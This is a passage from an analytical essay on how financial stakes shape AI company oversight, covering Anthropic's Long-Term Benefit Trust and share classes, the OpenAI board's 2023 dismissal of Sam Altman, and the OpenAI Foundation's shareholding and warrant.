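Anthropic has created a separate class of stock, Class E, for its staff but not its founders. Holders can vote only on certain limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), another Reuters report, described the stock in advance as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Class E has no economic rights, so on paper the employees vote without a financial stake.

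In practice, many employees have a financial stake. Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares or options, and Anthropic has option plans for its employees. An employee with $2 million of ordinary shares would gain $40,000 on average from the release with a 1% risk. A vote on a director affects releases only indirectly, so those shares will usually have a weaker effect on the vote than that figure suggests. But employees could easily learn that a candidate wanted to slow the company down, and work out what that might cost them. The vote brings people who own shares back into the decision about the one seat that determines whether the Trust has a majority.

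Employees differ from ordinary investors, though. They know the models better than almost any other shareholder, and probably better than most trustees. Some took the job because they were worried about AI. Staff might well vote for a strict candidate whom the committee disliked, and it is hard to think of another group of shareholders that would.

A bigger weakness is that employees get a say only after the committee has refused a candidate. The condition can block a director whom the board finds too demanding, but employees could not use this procedure to stop one who is too lenient if the committee approved the choice. Trustees who expect a refusal may also propose somebody more agreeable from the start, and outsiders would then not see that the check had affected the choice.

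A refusal could also leave the seat empty for a while. During the vacancy, the Trust's directors would again be unable to win a tied vote, unless the new charter dropped the chief executive's tie-breaking vote.

### Whether shareholders can override the Trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees and shareholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but that route closed when the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of shareholders can also make a change without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic calls this provision a "failsafe", needed because the Trust is an experiment that might go wrong.

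*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post from the website AI Lab Watch, objected that outsiders could not judge the failsafe without knowing how large a supermajority it required. It suggested that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach that threshold. Even unused, the power might deter the trustees from doing anything shareholders disliked. The post criticized the secrecy, without arguing that the Trust should have unlimited power, and inferred from Anthropic's silence that the details were probably weak.

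When loops examined the charter in October 2026, Anthropic had still not published the Trust Agreement or a separate Voting Agreement, which might bind the Trust to elect directors in certain ways. The charter gave shareholders no way to override the Trust. It allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the Trust and a supermajority of several share classes. From this, loops concluded that any power to dismantle the Trust must lie in the unpublished agreement. The prospectus, filed later that month, disclosed more of the terms, including the rules for appointing trustees.

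The prospectus also weakens the fear about Amazon and Google. Together they own 28% of the company, but their Class N shares carry no general vote. If the failsafe counts votes the way an ordinary resolution does, every shareholder except the founders could unite against the Trust and still have only 49.9%. The founders would start with 50.1%, and to reach a two-thirds threshold, for example, they would need about a third of the Class A votes, some of which they already hold. But the failsafe could instead count shares by class or by economic ownership, and then the large investors would matter again.

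Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes a similar view. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. Read broadly, that claim is hard to reconcile with three of the Trust's seats, because Anthropic states that the founders' vote does not extend to electing the Trust's directors and that employees vote only on limited matters. The claim fits the fourth seat much better, provided the founders can persuade the committee to refuse a candidate. It would fit the whole Trust if founders and employees together have the votes to amend the Trust.

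Some scholars think an override is good. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School compared Anthropic with OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that it could not easily remove and that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission.

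In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Boycotts, lawsuits and withdrawals by state pension funds followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever eventually gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the board had tried to prevent, and later spun off its whole ice cream business. Fried concludes that overseers whom no one can restrain may provoke a reaction that destroys what they were protecting. He thinks Anthropic's trustees will avoid this because they know that investors can remove them. He told Gioino that the trustees can push the company in a certain direction, but "they can't go too far".

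This is a reasonable account of how the Trust can survive, but, as the earlier example shows, it is less reassuring about safety. Shareholders have no wish to overrule a cautious Trust when the risk is high enough to cost them money too. They are most tempted to overrule it when a release would benefit them at everyone else's expense, which is also when disinterested trustees could do the most good. Fried and Reiter also had only three companies to compare, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested Anthropic's arrangement under pressure.

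The flotation also changes their argument, which they made before it. Thousands of dispersed investors would be fairly unlikely to remove the Trust, because they are difficult to organise. Seven founders who work together and hold a majority of the general vote can organise easily. If the founders care about safety as much as they claim to, they may be the shareholders least likely to remove a strict Trust, but an outside body is supposed to be useful when the founders are wrong.

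### What the trustees and their directors know

Anthropic's prospectus describes the Trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The first trustees fitted that description and included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute with a long history in national security.

The present trustees cover security, economics and global health well, but none of them has made a career in AI safety research. Kingston thought the danger of people losing control of AI systems had become less well represented than foreign policy or economic disruption. He noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The endorsement suggests that Bernanke takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that he can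 tell whether a particular set of tests has ruled it out.

Stubbs, who joined after Kingston wrote, narrows the gap a little, because he is at least used to questioning technical evidence outside his own field. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence and technology, and Kahn reports that he has written about whether scientists can reproduce research done with AI.

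The Trust's choice of directors follows the same pattern. Hastings built a very large technology company, Liddell knows government, and Narasimhan, according to Anthropic, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Narasimhan's experience is relevant because a drug company must also decide whether the evidence is good enough to release a product that could hurt people. But a regulator can refuse to approve a drug, and drug trials use methods that took decades to develop. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, so the Trust's directors hold the seats where technical evidence matters most, though neither is a specialist in it.

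Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety, and the appointments support his view. Experienced executives and public servants are good at noticing evasive answers, weak controls and a chief executive with too much power, and a company with these problems is unlikely to be safe. They are less likely to notice that a safety test measured the wrong thing, and must rely on specialists to tell them. Most of these specialists work for the company and may own its shares.

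## OpenAI's directors without equity and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board openly fought the company's management in November 2023, something Anthropic's trustees have not yet done. The board operated under rules that OpenAI had written in 2019 to keep directors' financial interests from influencing their decisions.

### The rules of 2019

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and soon needed more money than donors would give it. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company in which investors and employees could hold stakes with limited returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Such a high cap changes investors' incentives very little for years, because an investor whose stake has grown tenfold still gains from every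 further rise. The article *Non-profit motives* reports that a later change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and two rules limited the influence of directors' financial interests. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company at any one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission. OpenAI gave decisions about payouts as an example. Investors and employees also signed documents accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. The company's operating agreement, as quoted by the campaign Not For Private Gain, also put the duty to the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit".

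These rules governed only votes, so a director with a stake could still argue in the meeting, and the executives on the board could still influence what the other directors knew. The announcement also did not specify who would decide whether a vote involved a conflict. Directors could reasonably have concluded that most large decisions did, since a more cautious company will often pay its investors later or pay them less.

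On paper, the board was powerful. According to *Non-profit motives*, the board would decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. In principle, a few directors with no shares could therefore deny the largest investor access to the most valuable technology OpenAI ever made.

In 2019, five of OpenAI's eight directors came from outside the company. By November 2023 the board had only six directors, and three of them worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. The outsiders no longer had a majority. Departures had changed the balance without any change to the rules, as with the empty seat on Anthropic's board.

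### Five days in November

Much of the detailed evidence about what happened next comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. He accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, Reuters (2026) reported. In 2023 he took his concerns to Toner, and then to the other two outsiders. At their request he wrote a 52-page memo, using screenshots largely from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it only to the three of them, in a message set to delete itself, because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them.

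On Thursday 16 November, four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

| Director | Stake in the business | Signed the dismissal | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman | No direct stake | No | Returned as chief executive |
| Brockman | Yes | No | Returned as president |
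| Sutskever | Yes | Yes | Lost his board seat |
| D'Angelo | None | Yes | Stayed on the board |
| Toner | None | Yes | Left the board |
| McCauley | None | Yes | Left the board |

*Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) reports that Altman joined a video call at noon on Friday and found the board waiting. Altman testified at the trial that he had warned the directors that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and had called it "a terrible way to execute it" (Lopatto, 2026). They told him it was too late to stop. In the post, the board said Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company.

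The dismissal put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt. According to press reports that autumn, investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture firm, planned to buy the shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Because OpenAI was a private company, employees rarely had a chance to sell their shares.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning either, although the company had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's return with him, but on Sunday they announced that they stood by their decision. They replaced Murati, who by then was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

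On Monday Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on Murati's later recollections. Murati signed first. Sutskever signed too. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that morning, in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, that he had announced he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal. By 22 November the two sides had agreed that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had signed Altman's dismissal, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

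### What a shareholder would have done

One reading is that directors with no equity did something no shareholder would have done. If a more trustworthy chief executive would have raised the company's value by 10%, dismissing Altman would have benefited shareholders on average only if the chance of destroying the company was below about 9%. By Monday, with nine in ten employees threatening to leave, that chance must have looked far higher, and a board that cared only about the share price would have given in at once.

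Some of the directors seem to have used a different standard. Sutskever testified that executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As he remembered it, Toner replied that it would be consistent. In the early hours of Monday, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Both accounts come from people who by then disagreed with those directors, but the accounts fit the directors' conduct that weekend.

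The first decision, to dismiss Altman, was less unusual. Shareholders also want a chief executive who tells the board the truth, and ordinary boards dismiss people who mislead them.

The directors without stakes also could not have dismissed Altman alone. *Non-profit motives* describes a board that could remove a director by majority vote, and they had only three of the six votes. The fourth vote came from Sutskever, who told the court in May 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* puts the value of the whole business at $850 billion then, so he owned about 0.8% of it. At the late-2023 valuation, the same fraction would have been worth about $700 million, and he may well have owned a larger fraction before later investors bought in.

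If the directors had applied the 2019 conflict rule, neither Sutskever nor Brockman could have voted, and the outsiders would have outvoted Altman three to one. Sutskever's signature suggests that the directors did not treat the dismissal as a decision covered by that rule.

The directors who did not care about the share price still had a reason to give in. If OpenAI had collapsed, its research would probably have continued at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could supervise it. Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have had its position in the technology. "It all just doesn't disappear," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she had signed the employees' letter only because she feared they would all end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care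 less about safety. A threat to move the work elsewhere can therefore make overseers give in even when they have no financial stake.

### Information, preparation and allies

A second reading is that the directors were willing to oversee the company but badly equipped to do it. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, its most important product. This did not surprise her, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). McCauley testified that the structure could resist investors only if management kept the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The rules OpenAI announced in 2019 did not provide for the directors to have their own staff or sources of information.

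The directors therefore relied on insiders. Sutskever had believed what Murati told him without checking it with the other people involved, and he testified that the affair had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. Relying on second-hand accounts probably made it harder for the directors to defend their decision in public. Nadella testified that he never got clear answers from them about what Altman had done, and called the affair "amateur city". Murati, whose evidence had helped persuade the directors, complained that they had not followed a process people could trust.

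Sutskever thought his colleagues had rushed, lacked experience and taken poor legal advice. Some of the haste is understandable, because if they had consulted widely, Altman might have heard about it and organised his defence before they could act. But they could have written a fuller explanation in advance without telling anyone else. They could also have made sure that the new chief executive would stand by them through a few days of protest. Murati had told them she would stay only if they made the decision look legitimate. Toner thought Murati's own support would have done that, and testified that Murati was waiting to see how others would react without realising how much her own reaction mattered.

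This part of the story is not evidence against having directors without equity. Directors can have long board experience and good lawyers without owning shares, and those who do own shares can handle a dismissal just as clumsily. Shares might have given the directors a stronger reason to phone Microsoft first, but that call could easily have ended the attempt to remove Altman.

Microsoft had no vote on the board, yet it influenced who replaced the directors. WIRED reports that Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors. He objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for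 his views and that the board was free to ignore them. The board probably did have that legal right, but it was unlikely to ignore his views lightly after nearly losing all its staff to Microsoft.

### Whether safety was the reason

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. As Stokel-Walker recounts, WilmerHale attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required it to remove him. OpenAI never published the full report. Shivon Zilis, a former director whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, said she was most worried that OpenAI had not told the public what really happened.

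The former directors' sworn accounts mostly agree with the review about the motive. Toner testified that no single act had led to the dismissal. She and McCauley both described a pattern of dishonesty and resistance to the board's oversight. Murati called her own complaints "completely management related".

But some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Sutskever raised the same matter in his memo, about a model called GPT-4 Turbo, but later admitted that he did not know whether it had been reviewed. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that no board should accept it if Altman had released the model without a review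 and misled others about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side had paid Schizer at least $300,000 by then, and he was giving an opinion on facts he had not established himself.

The choice between "trust" and "safety" is a little misleading, because a board that gets its safety information from the chief executive cannot judge a release if it doubts what he tells it. But the directors were not weighing the chance of an accident against the money from a release, which is when a financial stake should matter most.

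Nearly everyone who gave evidence had something to protect. Murati and Sutskever now run companies that compete with OpenAI, Toner and McCauley had their reputations to defend, and Altman and Nadella were defending their companies in court. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Those claims concerned promises about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

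### Employees' shares as a counterforce

The 2019 rules kept most directors from owning shares but gave shares to the people whose cooperation the directors needed. An employee with $2 million in shares who thought there was a 30% chance that the dismissal would destroy the company faced an expected loss of $600,000. Signing the letter carried almost no risk, particularly once most colleagues had signed. Employees had accepted in writing that the mission came first, but this did not help the directors, because the documents described what the company owed its investors and staff and could not oblige anyone to keep working there.

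Money was surely not the only motive. Many employees liked Altman, and the board had given them no good reason to think he deserved to go. McCauley heard reports at the time that he and Brockman were phoning staff to complain of "an evil coup". The letter objected to how the directors had handled the dismissal. Campbell signed for the sake of safety. There is no way to tell how many people would have signed if they had had no stake in the company, but the pending sale gave hundreds of them the same financial reason to want the crisis over quickly.

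Employees with shares could put the same pressure on Anthropic's board. If the Trust's directors used their majority to dismiss Dario Amodei, the share price would react within minutes, and employees could see how much the decision had cost them. This pressure may be easier to resist in one respect, because employees who can sell their shares on a stock exchange depend less on a single sale that a crisis might cancel. But if they left for a competitor, the directors would face the same problem OpenAI's directors faced.

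### Willingness and power

The episode shows that people with no shares can be willing to defy investors, employees and a very popular chief executive, at least for a few days, but not that having no shares made them willing. Testing that would require a similar board of shareholders facing the same facts. The closest comparison is Sutskever, who owned a large stake, pressed for the dismissal before anyone else on the board, and was the first of the four to abandon it in public. He testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity and had changed sides because he did not want OpenAI to be destroyed. He may be right about his motives, although people can misjudge their own bias, as the advisers did in the valuation experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman.

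The evidence about power is stronger, because a single failure disproves the idea that a board with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive can always make the dismissal last. One case is not enough to establish how often such a board would fail. OpenAI's directors had explained very little, employees were waiting to sell shares, and a rich partner was ready to hire everybody. If any of these had been different, Altman might not have returned. A board that held back one model and published the test results that worried it would also ask much less of its staff than OpenAI's directors did.

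## The OpenAI Foundation's shares in the company it controls

In 2019 OpenAI wrote rules to prevent directors with a financial stake in the company from deciding its hardest questions. The restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 gave the nonprofit itself, which the directors govern, a stake in the company worth about $130 billion.

### What the nonprofit exchanged

Until then, the nonprofit controlled the business and had a claim on any profits left after investors reached their caps. That claim might have been worth trillions one day, but the nonprofit was still small. The OpenAI Foundation's 2024 tax return lists net assets of $21.1 million at the start of the year and $14 million at the end.

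The restructuring replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, which took the name OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of them and Microsoft about 27%. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. According to The Decoder, Microsoft had previously been entitled to about 49% of the profits, so it too accepted a smaller percentage in return for uncapped gains.

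According to OpenAI, the Foundation has special rights to appoint and replace directors. These rights resemble the Trust's Class T share at Anthropic but cover every board seat. Because they are separate from the ordinary shares, the Foundation should keep its control even if its 26% stake shrinks. The ordinary shares bring the Foundation money, which gives it a reason to care about the share price.

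### A smaller part of a bigger company

The Foundation's 26% stake has shrunk, because existing owners hold a smaller part of a company each time it sells new shares. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put the Foundation's holding at over $180 billion in February 2026, when new investors valued the company at $730 billion before adding their own money. That round eventually raised $122 billion, which brought the company's value to $852 billion and left the Foundation with roughly 21% of it.

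In November, OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and up to $9 billion more could follow (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). If the Foundation has neither bought nor sold shares, its holding is now worth about $260 billion. OpenAI's description of its structure still lists only the 26% stake from October 2025, so the later percentages here are estimates.

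| Date | Value of OpenAI | Foundation's shares | Percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | $500bn | $130bn | 26% |
| March 2026 | $852bn | Over $180bn | About 21% |
| November 2026 | $1,250bn | About $260bn | About 21% |

A stock market flotation would probably dilute the Foundation's stake again. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had filed confidentially for one in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead. Altman later ruled out 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*, and Deutscher says the plan is for 2027. Once the shares trade publicly, the Foundation could sell some far more easily than it can now. Its directors would also see every day what investors thought of the company's decisions.

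### What a fall in the price would cost

A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cut the value of the Foundation's shares by about $26 billion, enough to pay for more than 600 years of grants at the 2025 rate. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) summarises. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that the grants went to over 200 organisations for work such as teaching people about AI, training young people for technology jobs and supporting veterans' mental health.

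The Foundation has since begun giving much more. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the following year, Fortune (2026) reported. By early December it had approved grants worth that much and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the tax filing. The 10% fall would still equal 26 years of grants at $1 billion a year. It would also slightly exceed the $25 billion the Foundation has committed, with no deadline, to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

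One unpopular safety decision could cost the Foundation as much as everything it has promised to give, which might frighten a director. But the Foundation's present work depends little on the share price. If it lost half its wealth, it could still cover the $25 billion five times over, provided it could sell the shares at the lower price.

This weakens the charitable case for taking risks. In the earlier example, the foundation's extra grants had to do about 16 times as much good per dollar as ordinary money to justify a release with a 1% risk. That is harder to believe if the extra dollars will stay in OpenAI shares for decades. A director who expects the Foundation to spend much faster could reply that the money will do good soon enough.

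At $1 billion a year, the Foundation gives away about 0.4% of its wealth. American law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its investments annually, which would be $13 billion here, and limits how much of one business it can own. These rules do not apply to the Foundation because it still qualifies as a public charity. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why, and raises concerns about some of the current rules. A 5% payout would push the Foundation to sell shares, reducing its exposure to OpenAI. But its grants would depend more closely on the share price, so directors would feel a fall in the price sooner.

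### How the warrant changes the payoff

According to OpenAI, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" under its warrant if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the market price is above a set price when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets.

OpenAI has not disclosed the set price, the number of shares the warrant covers, or whether there is an upper limit. Its description also does not specify whether the Foundation must pay cash for the shares or receives shares worth the difference between the two prices.

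OpenAI's share price has roughly doubled since October 2025. If OpenAI counts the tenfold rise from that date, the price would have to rise fivefold again by October 2040, or by about 12% a year. That would be remarkable for a company already worth more than a trillion dollars, but many of OpenAI's investors are presumably hoping for something like it.

The warrant's size can be roughly estimated from the tax filing. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to price options, can convert the second figure into a rough number of shares. The warrant would cover about 90% as many shares as the Foundation already owns if the share price typically swings by 40% a year, and about 40% as many if it swings by 60%. The true figure could lie outside this range, because nobody can know how much a private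 company's share price will swing over 15 years.

Suppose the warrant is about to expire and covers half as many shares as the Foundation owns. A cautious plan would leave the share price at nine times its October 2025 level. A gamble would have a 50% chance of raising the price to 15 times that level and a 50% chance of returning it to that level.

| Final share price | Foundation's shares | Warrant | Total |
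| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as October 2025 | $130bn | $0 | $130bn |
| 9 times as high | $1,170bn | $0 | $1,170bn |
| 15 times as high | $1,950bn | $325bn | $2,275bn |

If it held only shares, the Foundation would prefer caution, which gives it $1,170 billion, to the gamble, which gives it $1,040 billion on average. The warrant raises the gamble's average value to the Foundation to about $1,200 billion. The Foundation would then have a financial reason to support a plan that loses money on average for every other shareholder, not counting the harm to the public.

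This is a problem more for the late 2030s than for today. When a warrant has many years left, its value rises and falls more smoothly with the share price. On the same Black–Scholes assumptions, a 1% rise in the share price at the end of 2025 would have raised the warrant's value by between 1.3% and 1.8%, and the warrant was then only 16% of the Foundation's wealth. In the example of the $1,000 billion company, owners of plain shares gained from release at any risk below 3%. Adding a warrant of this kind would raise that threshold to about 3.3%. An accident before 2040 could also make the warrant worthless, so the long wait gives the Foundation a reason to keep the company in business.

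### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation can dismiss OpenAI Group's directors, but most of the people who would vote on a dismissal are those same directors. At the restructuring, the Foundation's board consisted of Altman and seven directors whom OpenAI calls independent. All except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on OpenAI Group's board.

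OpenAI says the overlap is meant to keep commercial success tied to the mission and "to avoid fragmented governance". Shared directors do have one real advantage, which is that they keep the Foundation informed about the company. Toner learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and a Foundation whose directors never attended the company's board meetings could easily be as badly informed. But directors who have approved a product plan at one meeting will find it hard to judge it afresh at another, and they would have to overrule themselves if they got it wrong.

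Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt releases. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI promised that within a year of the restructuring, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano took such a seat in September 2026. If the board is otherwise unchanged, seven of the Foundation's nine directors still serve on both boards.

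Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Trust, has now been an overseer under both designs. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly. He estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these numbers were subjective.

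If Christiano is right, the Foundation has a financial reason to be careful as well as a moral one. A 4% chance of losing $260 billion is an expected loss of about $10 billion, or ten times what the Foundation pledged to give in a year. But much of the danger comes from other companies. If OpenAI slowed down alone, the Foundation would bear its part of the lost business but remove only some of the risk. Christiano thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination, although he also wants developers to slow down when necessary.

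Kolter and Christiano serve only on the Foundation's board, so they do not owe a director's duties to OpenAI Group's other shareholders. But the charity they govern still has a financial stake in the company, because it keeps nearly all its wealth in OpenAI Group shares. If they argue for a delay, they may have to explain to colleagues why the Foundation should become billions of dollars poorer, which an Anthropic trustee never has to do for their own organisation.

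Some of the Foundation's staff also come from the company. OpenAI announced in 2026 that Anna Makanju, then its vice president of global impact, would lead the Foundation's work with charities, and that Jeff Arnold, an early member of OpenAI, would direct the Foundation's operations. Their jobs concern grants and administration, so these appointments matter less for safety than the overlap between the boards. But they make the Foundation less likely to develop an outsider's view of OpenAI.

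### Whether the money serves the mission

OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), promised in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the business. When the restructuring was complete, Taylor (2025) added in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before artificial general intelligence arrives. The timing is important because, under the old caps, the nonprofit might have received its fortune only after AI had transformed the economy, which would be late to start paying for protection against the dangers.

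Taylor's argument works well when OpenAI succeeds by making a better product. A medical model that helps doctors and earns a profit advances the mission both through its use and through the Foundation's grants. But OpenAI can also raise its value by releasing a model before finishing the safety tests. The Foundation would share in that gain too, and its directors could not tell from the gain alone which kind of success had produced it.

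The stake can also be defended as compensation, an argument that has little to do with incentives. The nonprofit owned a valuable claim on future profits, and a charity's directors are not free to give its property away. If investors wanted shares without caps, the nonprofit had to be paid for what it would lose. Shares were an obvious form of payment, because OpenAI could hardly have found $130 billion in cash. Leaving the Foundation with no stake would have required another way to pay it. Independent financial advisers assisted the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring proceed after nearly a year of talks.

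Some critics think the nonprofit received too little in the restructuring. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a transaction at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. In his view, the nonprofit was selling its claim on the trillions OpenAI might earn if artificial general intelligence went well, and "they shouldn't sell it cheap."

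Whether the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth more than its 26% stake depends on the caps. Suppose investors and employees could have received at most $1,000 billion in total under the old structure. If OpenAI were ever worth $5,000 billion, the old claim would have been worth $4,000 billion, while the 26% stake would be worth $1,300 billion. If OpenAI never passed $1,000 billion, the old claim would have been worth nothing. With these caps, the old claim is worth more whenever the company's value exceeds about $1,350 billion, which is not far above its valuation in November 2026. But if the capped payments had totalled $4,000 billion, the 26% stake would still be worth more at a company value of $5,000 billion. The plan to raise the caps by 20% a year would also have reduced the value of the old claim.

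OpenAI answers complaints like Mowshowitz's by saying that the Foundation also has the warrant. This is a partial answer at best, because the warrant pays nothing until the share price has risen more than tenfold, and outsiders cannot calculate how much of the old claim it replaces without knowing how many shares it covers.

The old claim also affected incentives in a way that neither side of this dispute emphasises. While OpenAI was worth much less than the total of the caps, the nonprofit gained very little from an ordinary rise in the company's value, so it was closer to a disinterested overseer. As the value approached that total, the claim would have behaved like an option and rewarded taking large risks. With ordinary shares, the Foundation gains from any growth, but it has less reason than it would with an option to hope for a spectacular result whatever the risk.

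Another criticism is that the Foundation keeps almost all its wealth in a single company, so it could not survive the loss of its OpenAI shares as a charity with a broad portfolio could. A serious accident involving OpenAI would also reduce the value of the Foundation's money for AI resilience just when people needed it most. Deutscher cites reports that OpenAI has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, about 13 times its annualised revenue of $50 billion. If a long delay frightened the investors who help pay those bills, the Foundation could lose much more than the income from one model.

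Ellen Aprill's worry that directors may be dazzled by potential profits is harder to test. The attorneys general who approved the restructuring attached conditions on oversight and acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Nobody has shown that a particular director approved something unsafe to protect the endowment. But in January 2025 the directors governed a charity with $14 million, and by the end of the year they governed the richest charity in the United States, with more assets than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation. That change probably affected how they thought about OpenAI's growth.

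These criticisms conflict over how much of OpenAI the Foundation should own. If it had started with the 50% Mowshowitz wanted, later dilution would have left it with about 40%, and a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would now cost it around $50 billion instead of $26 billion. People who worry about concentration and temptation should want it to own less. Both sides could be satisfied if the Foundation received a larger payment and then followed proposals to diversify by gradually exchanging its OpenAI shares for other investments. It would keep its special voting rights and could afford more grants, and its directors would have less reason to worry about how delaying a release would affect the share price.

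## Who can stop a release, and whether they may weigh money

Whether an overseer owns shares affects safety only if the overseer can hold a model back. The model in the earlier example carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe but would gain shareholders $20 billion on average if the company released it now. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive normally decides whether to release such a model. The companies differ in who can overrule him and in whether those people may count the $20 billion as a reason to release it.

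### The model at OpenAI

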